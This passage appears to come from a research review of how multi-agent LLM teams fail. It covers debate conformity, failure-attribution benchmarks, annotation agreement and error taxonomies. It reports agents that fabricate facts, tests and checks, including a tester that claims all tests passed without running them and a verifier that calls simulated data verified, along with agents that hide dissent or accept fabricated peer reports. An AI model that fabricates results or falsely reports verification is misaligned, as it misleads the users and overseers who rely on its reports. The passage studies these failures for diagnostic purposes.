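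Debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers for all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on mathematics. The largest loss was 12 percentage points, when one Llama agent debated general knowledge with two weaker Mistral agents. The largest gain was 5.6 points, also on general knowledge, for a group with one agent of each kind. Many of the other changes were small compared with the variation between repetitions.

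When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but the number of harmful changes did not fall significantly and in many cases rose.

These counts do not show how many changes the other agents caused, because a model may change its answer simply when asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with only their answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

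When asked again without seeing other agents' answers, agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they could see the others' choices. These 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. The rates vary widely between models. When asked again on their own, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

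Discussion also gave the group no advantage over reconsidering alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after agents reconsidered, whether or not they saw each other's reasoning. Discussion used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. This result fits the finding of Choi and colleagues and means that some of the harmful changes Wynn and colleagues counted would probably have happened without discussion.

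### When discussion can overturn a wrong majority

Discussion can help more when agents hold different facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested this with an imaginary hiring panel. All five agents read a briefing that favours the weaker of two candidates. Each also has private notes, which together show that the other candidate is stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent recommends a candidate and may reveal one note.

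The researchers describe the outcome with three rates:

- *c* is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is the chance that such an agent also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents who see disagreement move towards the correct answer.

If almost everyone starts out wrong, the correct minority grows only when open disagreement corrects more agents than conformity converts, that is, when (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*. This gives a critical value for *c*:

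c* = γ / (γ + a)

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. The correct minority initially grows by 16% per round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they hide it 70% of the time. In the February example, the third agent could correct the group later if it said 29 but still privately believed 28.

Across nine models, discussion helped less as the measured *c* rose above the critical value. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks but was unclear on the third, MuSiQue. Telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement made them hide their disagreement less often and increased the gain from discussion.

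Models that reason before answering gained less from discussion, and turning reasoning off increased the gain. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well, and they tended to reveal the notes that supported their own choice. Some of the apparent conformity may be ordinary persuasion, because the measurement counts an agent that changes its mind in response to new evidence as having hidden its disagreement and then adopted the majority's view.

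Reasoning had the opposite effect when agents already had the information they needed. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of cases when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. Without reasoning, they switched in 16.7% of cases when the peers supposedly belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers supposedly belonged to another, although the answers were equally wrong.

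These differences limit how far the debate taxonomy applies to newer systems. Most of its agents were small or medium-sized open-weight models, and most of its tasks had a single short answer. Soffer and colleagues found 40.8% conformity in Llama 3.2 3B and no more than 16.9% in any other model. Pitre and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as one of the three agents in their standard team, so their groups may have followed wrong majorities more readily than groups of stronger models would.

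## Tracing a failed run back to its first error

A label such as "premature consensus" or "incorrect verification" describes how a run went wrong, but a developer repairing the system also needs to know where the first error occurred. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step failure attribution. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The team's program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. Tracing the error means working back from that answer, past every message that repeats "Quincy", to the one that introduced it.

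### Who&When and the decisive step

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions established the task in 2025 with the benchmark Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, another set of tasks for agents that use tools. Magentic-One produced 58, and the other 126 come from CaptainAgent, a system built on AG2 in which a manager assembles a new group of experts for each task. Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run.

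The decisive step in a failed run is the earliest one whose correction, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. In the bill-splitting run, a correct program at step 2 would have led to a correct delivery, so the coder's rounding is the decisive step. Correcting the tester's false report at step 4 might also have led to success, since a real test would have exposed the missing cent, but that step comes later.

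This definition describes an experiment, but annotators usually only read the trace and imagine how the run would have continued. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label made this way can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to save the state of a run, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue.

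Even a run restarted from a saved state can diverge from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states of a simulated task whose tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, but they continued differently from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed, because they lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. A language model would add further variation.

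### How accurate automatic attribution is

The first automatic methods showed a language model the whole trace at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the original Who&When experiments, in which a model that read the whole trace named the right agent in 51–54% of runs and the right step in about 13%.

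By November 2026, the best results on Who&When had risen to about 70% for the agent and 46% for the step. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, achieved them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a method that works backwards from the final answer:

1. Software keeps every step taken by the agent that gave the final answer.
2. It adds earlier steps that are linked to these by an assignment, a handoff, or a distinctive number, name or quotation.
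3. A language model reads the selected steps in detail, along with a short outline of the whole run.
4. The model names the decisive step and the responsible agent.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better instructions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the original method of reading the whole trace found the right step in 17% of runs. When Luo and colleagues gave the model full traces with their own instructions, it found the right step in 37%. Selecting and organising the evidence added another eight percentage points. Luo and colleagues also supplied the correct answer to each question, which a developer often wouldn't have.

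Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably locate the failure from these records. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore includes each agent's full input and a working copy of the system. It contains 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

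A model that could search these traces named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Its accuracy fell to 54% and 17% without the inputs and system description, and rose to 66.7% and 33.3% when it could also rerun steps to test its hypotheses. Early failures were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for failures early in a run, compared with 52% for late ones.

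Long runs make the search even harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The median run continued for 48 steps after its decisive error. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging total. The paper's best method found the exact step of the error in 24.1% of runs. It found the responsible role in 51.1%, but always naming the most common role for each source of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time.

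The highest scores come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates its 12,326 runs by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The table compares results for finding the exact step, the hardest version of the task, with results for identifying the agent.

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 184 | 70% | 46% |
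| TraceElephant | Natural | 220 | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 1,140 | 51% | 24% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One runs | Inserted | 811 | 84% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues obtained the 81% result, but the same method found the exact step in only 31% of the natural Magentic-One failures in Who&When. Natural runs are longer, which explains part of the gap, but inserted errors can also contain wording that makes them easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation, so it could not compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one system in Who&When Pro and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (66% to 48%) but much lower on natural ones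 (20% to 55%).

The benchmarks also differ in which step they count as the correct answer. LongRCA Bench uses the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that no agent repairs. In the bill-splitting run, this is again the coder's rounding. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and it assigns the failure to a verifier that misses an error it was responsible for catching. Under that rule, the failure step would be the tester's false report at step 4, or arguably step 5, since the planner could still have asked for the program's output. A method could therefore find the origin of an error and still be marked wrong on TraceElephant.

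People also disagree about the exact step. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels are probably better than a single annotator's. Still, the best method's 24.1% accuracy looks less poor given that annotators agreed on the step only 40.3% of the time.

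### Where 95 failures began

Wang and colleagues recorded the kind of error that started each failure, as well as the step where it occurred. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 come from Who&When (29 from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent) and seven from the human-labelled part of the MAST data.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the traces. A separate instance read each trace in full and filled in a record of 38 fields, citing specific steps or lines where applicable. The researchers did not measure agreement with human annotators. The sample wasn't random, because they worked through the traces in batches until their budget ran out and left out seven very long ones. The Who&When runs they annotated are similar in typical length to the whole benchmark, though.

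| First error | Meaning | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | An agent had adequate information but chose badly | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted something that it had not observed or done | 25 | 26% |
| Misread observation | An agent misread or dropped information in its input | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | A tool or the connection to it was at fault | 7 | 7% |
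| Specification | The task description was defective and the agent could not have known | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system was at fault | 1 | 1% |

Fabrication includes invented facts, searches and checks, as well as placeholders. In one run, an agent passed "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool in place of a real access key, and the tool reported success. The kind of error was the hardest field to annotate in a pilot on 20 traces, and Wang and colleagues expect a human check would move some runs to a different row. The exact percentages are unreliable, though the order of the two largest categories is fairly safe.

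In 58 of the 95 failed runs, the first error occurred while an agent was planning or carrying out an action. In 71, the error first affected the team's information or plans, such as a list of facts or an account of what a web page showed, rather than damaging a file or breaking a tool.

The two main systems failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 59 |
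| First error was a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| First error occurred while the task was being set up | 0% | 20% |
| Trace contained contrary evidence | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from first error to symptom | 18 | 5 |

By these percentages, two of the 25 fabrications occurred in Magentic-One and 23 in CaptainAgent, so the overall figure of 26% depends heavily on how many runs of each system the sample contains. CaptainAgent's manager also sometimes gave the group a garbled or different task, which never happened in the Magentic-One runs. The experts then never saw the user's question, so they could solve the task they were given correctly and still fail.

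In the Who&When runs, the first error came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, which would be step 9 of 50. The symptom followed a median of 5.5 steps later, but the mean gap was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. The median gap was five steps for fabrications and 8.5 for misread observations. Wang and colleagues suggest that teams accept an invented fact quickly and report it within a few turns. But the difference may arise only because nearly all the fabrications occurred in CaptainAgent, whose runs are short.

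The human labels in Who&When, which the annotator did not use, provide an outside check on these origins. The annotator chose the same step as the humans in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the humans had marked the step that acted on it. In the other 11 it chose a later step, mostly because the humans had marked a real error that the team then repaired, while a different error caused the failure.

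Overall, the annotator placed 59% of the origins within one step of the human label, with 66% for CaptainAgent and 45% for Magentic-One. The Magentic-One result is stronger evidence that the annotator does better than chance, because guessing is harder in longer runs. A random guess would fall within one step about 31% of the time in a run of nine steps, the median for CaptainAgent, but only 9% of the time in a run of 33 steps, the median for Magentic-One, so the annotator was well above chance on the long runs. This comparison tests only where an error began, not what kind of error it was.

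### Contrary evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on it in only seven.

In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to a list of gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. It already had the information it needed to reject the result, so a stronger search tool would not have helped.

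Noticing a problem never led to a full correction in these runs. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 14 others an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by asking a teammate to verify a claim. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but only four responses removed even part of the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the team was repeating itself, but it typically changed the next action without correcting the belief that had caused the loop.

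These numbers cover only failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence, corrects the error and completes the task, the run succeeds and never enters the sample. The seven cases out of 68 therefore do not show how often agents use such evidence in general. Sampling only failed runs also makes it unsurprising that no response fully removed the error, as with the recovery failures in debates. An annotator who knows that a run failed can recognise a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

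If the annotation is roughly right, the figures show that most of these failures were detectable from information the team already had. A reviewer could have caught them by comparing the team's claims with the tool results and messages in the trace, without knowing the correct answer.

### Why a symptom does not identify a cause

The 44 runs that Wang and colleagues marked with incorrect verification had five different kinds of first error:

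| First error | Runs marked "incorrect verification" | Share of those 44 | Share of all 95 failures | What a verifier would have had to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | 36% | 42% | Whether the choice fits the task and the available facts |
| Fabrication | 16 | 36% | 26% | Whether the claimed fact or action has a source in the trace |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | 14% | 8% | Whether the team received the user's actual question |
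| Misread observation | 4 | 9% | 11% | Whether the claim matches the original tool result |
| Defective brief | 2 | 5% | 4% | Whether the task description is complete and consistent |

Fabrications and corrupted handoffs are somewhat more common among the 44 runs with this label than in the whole sample, but a developer who saw only the label would still have little idea what to repair. Telling the verifier to be more thorough could help with some of the 16 fabrications, but it would not help a team that had received the wrong question, because the verifier would still check the answer against that question.

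Other labels are more informative. Of the 15 runs marked as task derailment, nine began with a faulty handover of the task, so the team never had the user's objective. Even so, each of the ten most frequent MAST modes corresponded to at least four combinations of the phase in which the error began and the part of the system it affected.

Knowing how a team is organised can help to interpret its symptoms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, found that withheld and ignored information was typical of teams that pass work forward in stages, while verification failures were typical of teams with a central coordinator. Giving a small language model a description of how each team was connected, and of how common each MAST mode was in teams of that kind, raised its average score for assigning the 14 modes (macro-F1) from 0.173 to 0.350. The output is still a list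 of symptoms, and part of the gain may come from the frequencies alone, since a model given the common labels can match them more often without interpreting the trace any better.

Wang and colleagues connected the origins of errors to repairs by judging which safeguards could have detected and reached each error. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the failures, compared with 67% for a precise agreement on the task at the start and 43% for checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them. Requiring a source for every stored fact would have reached only 38%, but it was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, mostly because it would have rejected fabrications.

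Returning the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough to fix 35 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated the error.

Nobody has tested these safeguards on the 95 runs, and judgements of this kind may be optimistic. On other tasks, even the targeted repairs by Luan and colleagues fixed only about 20% of failed runs, so a run can still fail after a safeguard addresses an error.

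### Answers that no agent gave

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same unusual ending. The model provider's content filter rejected the request while the orchestrator was answering its routine questions about the team's progress. The orchestrator stopped, and the harness supplied the final answer.

The researchers then searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When traces for this crash and found it in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness still printed an answer after the crash. This finding is the most secure in the study because it doesn't depend on the language-model annotator.

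MAST has no label for a harness that answers on the team's behalf, and the Who&When labels hide the problem because they must name an agent. They name the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web browser agent, in 21. The browser agent may well have made a serious mistake in those runs. But under the benchmark's definition, correcting that mistake must lead to success. The correction would therefore have had to prevent the filter from stopping the orchestrator, either by letting the team finish sooner or by keeping the offending text out of the request.

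These runs also distort the comparison of attribution methods. A method that correctly traced such a failure to the harness would be marked wrong, while one that had learned to attribute failures to the browser agent would often be marked correct. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks label the affected runs and that developers report them separately from agents' errors.

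## How far the labels can be trusted

Labels can be uncertain even in runs where the harness worked, because two careful readers of the same trace may choose different ones.

### How well people agree

MAST's kappa of 0.88 came from a handful of traces, labelled by annotators who had just spent hours agreeing on the definitions. Cemri and colleagues have released all the traces that three experts each labelled in their agreement tests, 21 in total.

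Luan and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 536 failed web tasks from their repair experiment, using only four categories, which they had condensed from MAST. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples and then labelled the runs independently. For each run, they marked every category that applied, chose a main one and picked the earliest step where a repair could begin.

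The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works with three or more annotators. Kappa was 0.62 for the main category. If the annotators used the four categories equally often, two of them would agree by chance in 25% of runs, so a kappa of 0.62 would mean they agreed in about 72% (0.25 + 0.62 × 0.75). That percentage would be somewhat higher if they used some categories more than others.

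The repair study's 0.62 and MAST's 0.88 measure agreement on different questions. A MAST annotator decides separately whether each mode is present, so two annotators who both see a repeated step and a broken constraint agree fully. In the repair study, annotators judge which problem is the main one, so the same two would disagree if one chose the repetition and the other the broken constraint. The lower figure means that people often disagree about which problem mattered most, which is usually what a developer wants to know. It isn't evidence that MAST's figure was inflated.

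The annotators agreed better on where to intervene. All three picked the same step in 73.9% of runs, and at least two did so in 95.9%. An average pair therefore agreed in about 81% of runs, twice the 40.3% in LongRCA Bench, though Luan and colleagues asked for a point where a repair could begin, whereas the LongRCA Bench annotators had to find the decisive error. A fourth annotator then reviewed every run and could overrule the other three. The final categories differed from the three annotators' combined labels in 113 runs (21%).

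In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reported higher agreement on a similar task. They collected 170 failed runs and assigned each to one of nine categories, based on the first failure from which the agents never recovered. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. Given how common each category is in this data, that means two or three disagreements per pair. A checklist of yes/no questions for each category probably helped. However, the 30 runs came from the same three systems that the annotators had used to write the definitions, so annotators new to the definitions might agree less, as with MAST.

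### Rare modes

A high overall kappa can hide poor agreement on rare modes. Suppose two annotators read 100 runs and each marks information withholding in two of them:

| Runs that both marked | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 96% | −0.02 |

If one annotator picks a single different run, kappa falls by half, while raw agreement barely changes. A reliable estimate of kappa for a rare mode therefore requires many examples. In MAST's 400 runs with open-weight models, the LLM annotator marked information withholding twice. At that rate, researchers would have to label about 4,000 runs to find 20 examples. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed about 22 minutes per run, so labeling 4,000 runs would take each annotator nearly 1,500 hours.

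### Disagreement between language models

Language models can label thousands of runs, but they too disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B classify failures of multi-agent systems. Each model received the system's final response, the correct answer and the same definitions. The models often agreed on whether a response was broadly correct but chose different types of failure.

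In one run, the team replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B labeled this reply an empty answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled it a wrong fact. The choice of label affects one of the study's main findings, that about 75% of failures are silent, meaning that the team returns a plausible but unusable answer without an error message. That figure includes incomplete answers (48%) and wrong facts (28%) but not empty answers (16%), so the reply would count as a silent failure under Gemini's label and an explicit failure under GPT-OSS's.

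Ma and colleagues give no agreement statistic, so it is unclear how often this happens. The models also did not receive the runtime signals that reveal crashes and timeouts. Some teams found the correct answer but kept reviewing it until time ran out, and a model that sees the correct answer may count such a run as a success. Access to the full trace would prevent this mistake, but it would not settle how to classify refusals, because none of the definitions fits them well.

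Even perfect annotators would often give different labels to two runs of the same task. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks, 68.0% of the reruns reproduced the original failure, and all three reruns did so in only 41.4% of cases. Plain reruns seldom solved these tasks, so most of the other reruns must have failed in a different way. A developer who wants to know how a multi-agent system usually fails at a task therefore needs labels from several runs.

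### Labels in successful runs

A label can be correct and still not explain why a run failed. In Cemri and colleagues' small blind comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs, the published percentages for verification are consistent with these counts:

| Mode | 22 successful runs | 38 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | 4 (18%) | 10 (26%) |

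Missing or incomplete verification was no more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Incorrect verification was eight percentage points more common in failed runs, which is less than one standard error (11 points). Successful runs received about one label on average, and failed runs about 1.3.

Cemri and colleagues respond that a flaw can be real even if it doesn't cause the task to fail. A team may check its work badly and still succeed because the work contains no serious error. In the bill-splitting example, the tester's false report would have done no harm if the coder's program had been correct, but it would still have shown that the tester didn't test the program.

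This is a good argument for using the labels to find weaknesses. But it also means that a label's frequency does not measure how many failures the flaw caused. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of good and bad checks in runs that contained an error worth catching.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found a much larger difference for incorrect verification. They applied MAST to an agent that investigates computer outages, with three different models:

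| Model | Incorrect verification in successful runs | Incorrect verification in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |

In an early account of such runs, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (December 2025) described verification failures as nearly universal. The Gemini figures don't support this, because only 14% of Gemini's successful runs had such a failure. They do support the later description of incorrect verification as a strong predictor of failure, provided that knowing a run's outcome did not influence the annotator.

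Step repetition showed no such pattern. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. This 12-point gap could be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 11 points if about a quarter of 100 Gemini runs failed.

Sebin and colleagues, who appear to have analysed the same runs, suggest that repetition can be useful. An agent may query a metric several times to see whether a service is recovering, and Gemini may sometimes fail because it does this too little. But the agent that Jha and colleagues describe worked on recorded data, so repeating a query would have returned the same values. Jha and colleagues also found that most repeated tool calls reran a failed call without correcting it. The repetition was therefore probably wasteful but seldom decided the outcome, which fits Cemri and colleagues' argument about non-fatal flaws.

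### Older and newer models

MAST's percentages also depend on which models the teams used. Of the 1,642 traces, 721 came from teams running on GPT-4o and 200 from teams running on CodeLlama, which dates from 2023. The table compares the category shares in the 400 runs with open-weight models with those in the whole collection:

| Runs | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
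| ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| ChatDev with CodeLlama | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| MetaGPT with CodeLlama | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| All MAST traces | 44% | 32% | 24% |

In MetaGPT, verification failures made up 61% of the failure labels with Qwen and 24% with CodeLlama, although their number rose slightly, from 130 to 137. The share fell only because other kinds of failure became much more common. A developer who looked only at the percentages might conclude that CodeLlama was better at checking its work.

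The frequency of some failure modes changed much more than others between models. In 100 ChatDev runs per model, reasoning-action mismatch rose from 20 runs with Qwen to 93 with CodeLlama, task derailment rose from 9 to 76, and conversation reset rose from 2 to 50. Step repetition had little room to increase because it already appeared in 96 runs with Qwen.

CodeLlama, the weakest model, may have strongly influenced the published percentages. Its 200 runs received 1,381 labels, almost seven per run. If the other 1,442 runs averaged three labels each, CodeLlama would account for about a quarter of all labels but only 12% of the runs.

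The outage investigations give some idea of how newer models fail. Sebin and colleagues found an average of 2.6 failure modes per failed run with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, Kimi K2 in 7% and Gemini in none. Better models may almost eliminate some failure modes while others, such as incorrect verification, remain common.

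However, these results cannot replace MAST's percentages. All three models date from 2025, and the agent worked alone, so it could not withhold information from teammates or ignore their advice. Luan and colleagues tested teams of agents running on a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but their four categories leave out MAST's verification modes.

Newer models may also make better use of evidence. In the older Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues found that agents often had evidence against an error in their input but did not act on it. Jha and colleagues found few cases of ignored evidence, and their agents more often failed because they never retrieved the relevant data. The tasks were very different, so the models may not be the only reason for this contrast.

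### A replication that is not one

Jha and colleagues also list a frequency for each of MAST's 14 modes and present the list as results from their own runs. The figures are the same as MAST's, except that 0.85% is rounded to 0.8%, so they are probably MAST's results rather than new ones.

The figures almost certainly come from MAST's own data. They include 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although the outage investigator worked with no other agents. They also contradict the study's other results. Incorrect verification makes up 9.1% of the labels in the list, but it appeared in 94% of failed GPT-OSS-120B runs. Those runs averaged 5.3 modes each, so it would make up about 18% of their labels. The same calculation gives about 25% for Gemini's failed runs.

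The mistake affects Jha and colleagues' conclusion that their new design eliminates system design and verification failures, which they say account for over two-thirds of the failures they observed. That fraction is the sum of MAST's 44.2% and 23.5%, so it describes mostly programming and mathematics teams, not outage investigations. The mistake does not affect their comparisons of successful and failed runs, because those figures differ from MAST's and vary by model.

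### What the categories leave out

The failures that researchers find also depend on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 that developers reported on GitHub. The papers mostly describe problems with planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports concentrate on tools, infrastructure and connections to other software. Developers may report a broken connection more readily than a poor plan, so the difference doesn't establish which kind of failure is more common in practice.

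Even systems that do related work can fail in different ways. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three systems by hand. Incorrect code accounted for 48% of failures in a programming team built with AutoGen and 46% in SWE-Agent. The rest of the AutoGen team's failures came from dividing the task poorly or reaching the round limit, while SWE-Agent's came from editing the code wrongly or looking in the wrong place. RCLAgent, a diagnostic system, failed mostly by missing critical records or querying performance data incorrectly. None of these categories appears under the same name in MAST.

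MAST also has no code for hallucination, where a model makes up content. Cemri and colleagues recognise hallucination as a limitation of language models, but they concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce. In a short sample trace from the instructions for their annotation software, one agent needs the sum of 1 and 1, another answers 3, and the first agent thanks it and declares the task complete. An annotator could mark the first agent's failure to check the answer but would have no specific label for the false answer.

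In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, an average of 5.7 per trace. The taxonomy has two codes for hallucination. Text-only hallucination covers statements that are unfounded or that conflict with real-world knowledge. Tool-related hallucination covers invented tool outputs and claims about abilities that a tool does not have. In one trace, an agent said that a list of files did not contain the paths it expected, without looking further, and the annotators marked this as a text-only hallucination.

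The same behaviour can have different names in TRAIL and MAST. In one TRAIL trace, an agent announced that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the instructions for that agent. TRAIL's annotators called this a tool selection error, while a MAST annotator would probably choose reasoning-action mismatch. Deshpande and colleagues also gave TRAIL's software agent extra constraints, such as output length limits, partly to provoke errors, so the frequencies in TRAIL are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

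AgentRx has a category called "invention of new information". Barke and colleagues counted it only when it was the critical failure, so the figures are close to origin shares. Misinterpretation of tool output is a separate category, which covers an agent's errors about its own tool results or a teammate's. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Invention of new information | Misinterpretation of tool output |
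|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, a single agent serving retail customers | 39 | 1 (3%) | 8 (21%) |
| Flash, a team that investigates cloud incidents | 42 | 4 (10%) | 14 (33%) |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 4 (9%) | 15 (34%) |
| Sample from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 8 (18%) | 15 (33%) |
| Total | 170 | 17 (10%) | 52 (31%) |

Barke and colleagues' total of 10% for invention is much lower than the 26% that Wang and colleagues found for fabrication, but the two studies agree closely on Magentic-One, with 9% and 7% of its failures respectively. Both drew their Magentic-One runs from Who&When. Most of the difference in the totals therefore seems to come from the many CaptainAgent runs in Wang and colleagues' sample.

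The definitions also differ. AgentRx's category includes leaving out relevant information without a good reason, so some of the 17 cases may not involve an invented claim. But an agent's wrong report of a number from a real tool result would probably count as a misinterpretation under AgentRx, even though its teammates still receive a false claim. The 10% also excludes inventions that were not the critical failure. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, almost seven per run, but only one in each run could be the critical failure.

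AgentRx covers failures caused by safety filters or blocked access, which MAST omits. Barke and colleagues put 9 of the 44 Magentic-One failures (20%) in this category, which would include crashes like those that Wang and colleagues found. But neither TRAIL's hallucination codes nor AgentRx's invention category records whether another agent acted on the invented content.

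## Claims that agents accept from each other without checking

An agent's false statement usually harms a team only when another agent relies on it. In the bill-splitting run, this took four steps:

1. An agent asserts something. The tester writes that all tests passed.
2. A teammate receives the claim. The tester's message enters the planner's input.
3. The teammate relies on the claim without checking it. The planner neither runs the program nor asks for its output.
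4. The run suffers. The user receives the faulty program.

To show that an agent's claim is false, an annotator has to compare it with what the agent did or saw. To show that a teammate received the claim, the annotator needs the teammate's full input, since a message can arrive too late to matter. The teammate's next actions show whether it relied on the claim. Harm is the hardest to establish, because the annotator has to judge whether the run would have succeeded if the teammate had checked the claim. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps.

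Whether an agent accepts a claim can also depend on the sender's role. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a fabricated report from a peer but adopted the same report when it came from a sub-agent to which they had delegated the work.

### Inventions, mistakes and true claims

The planner would probably have behaved the same way if the tester's report had been an honest mistake, or if it had been true:

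| What the tester did | Kind of claim | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran the program but reported that all tests passed | Fabrication | The trace contains no test run |
| It ran the $100.00 case, misread three shares of $33.33 as adding up to $100.00 and reported a pass | Honest mistake | The program's output contradicts the report |
| It ran a correct program, read the output correctly and reported a pass | True claim | There is no error to expose |

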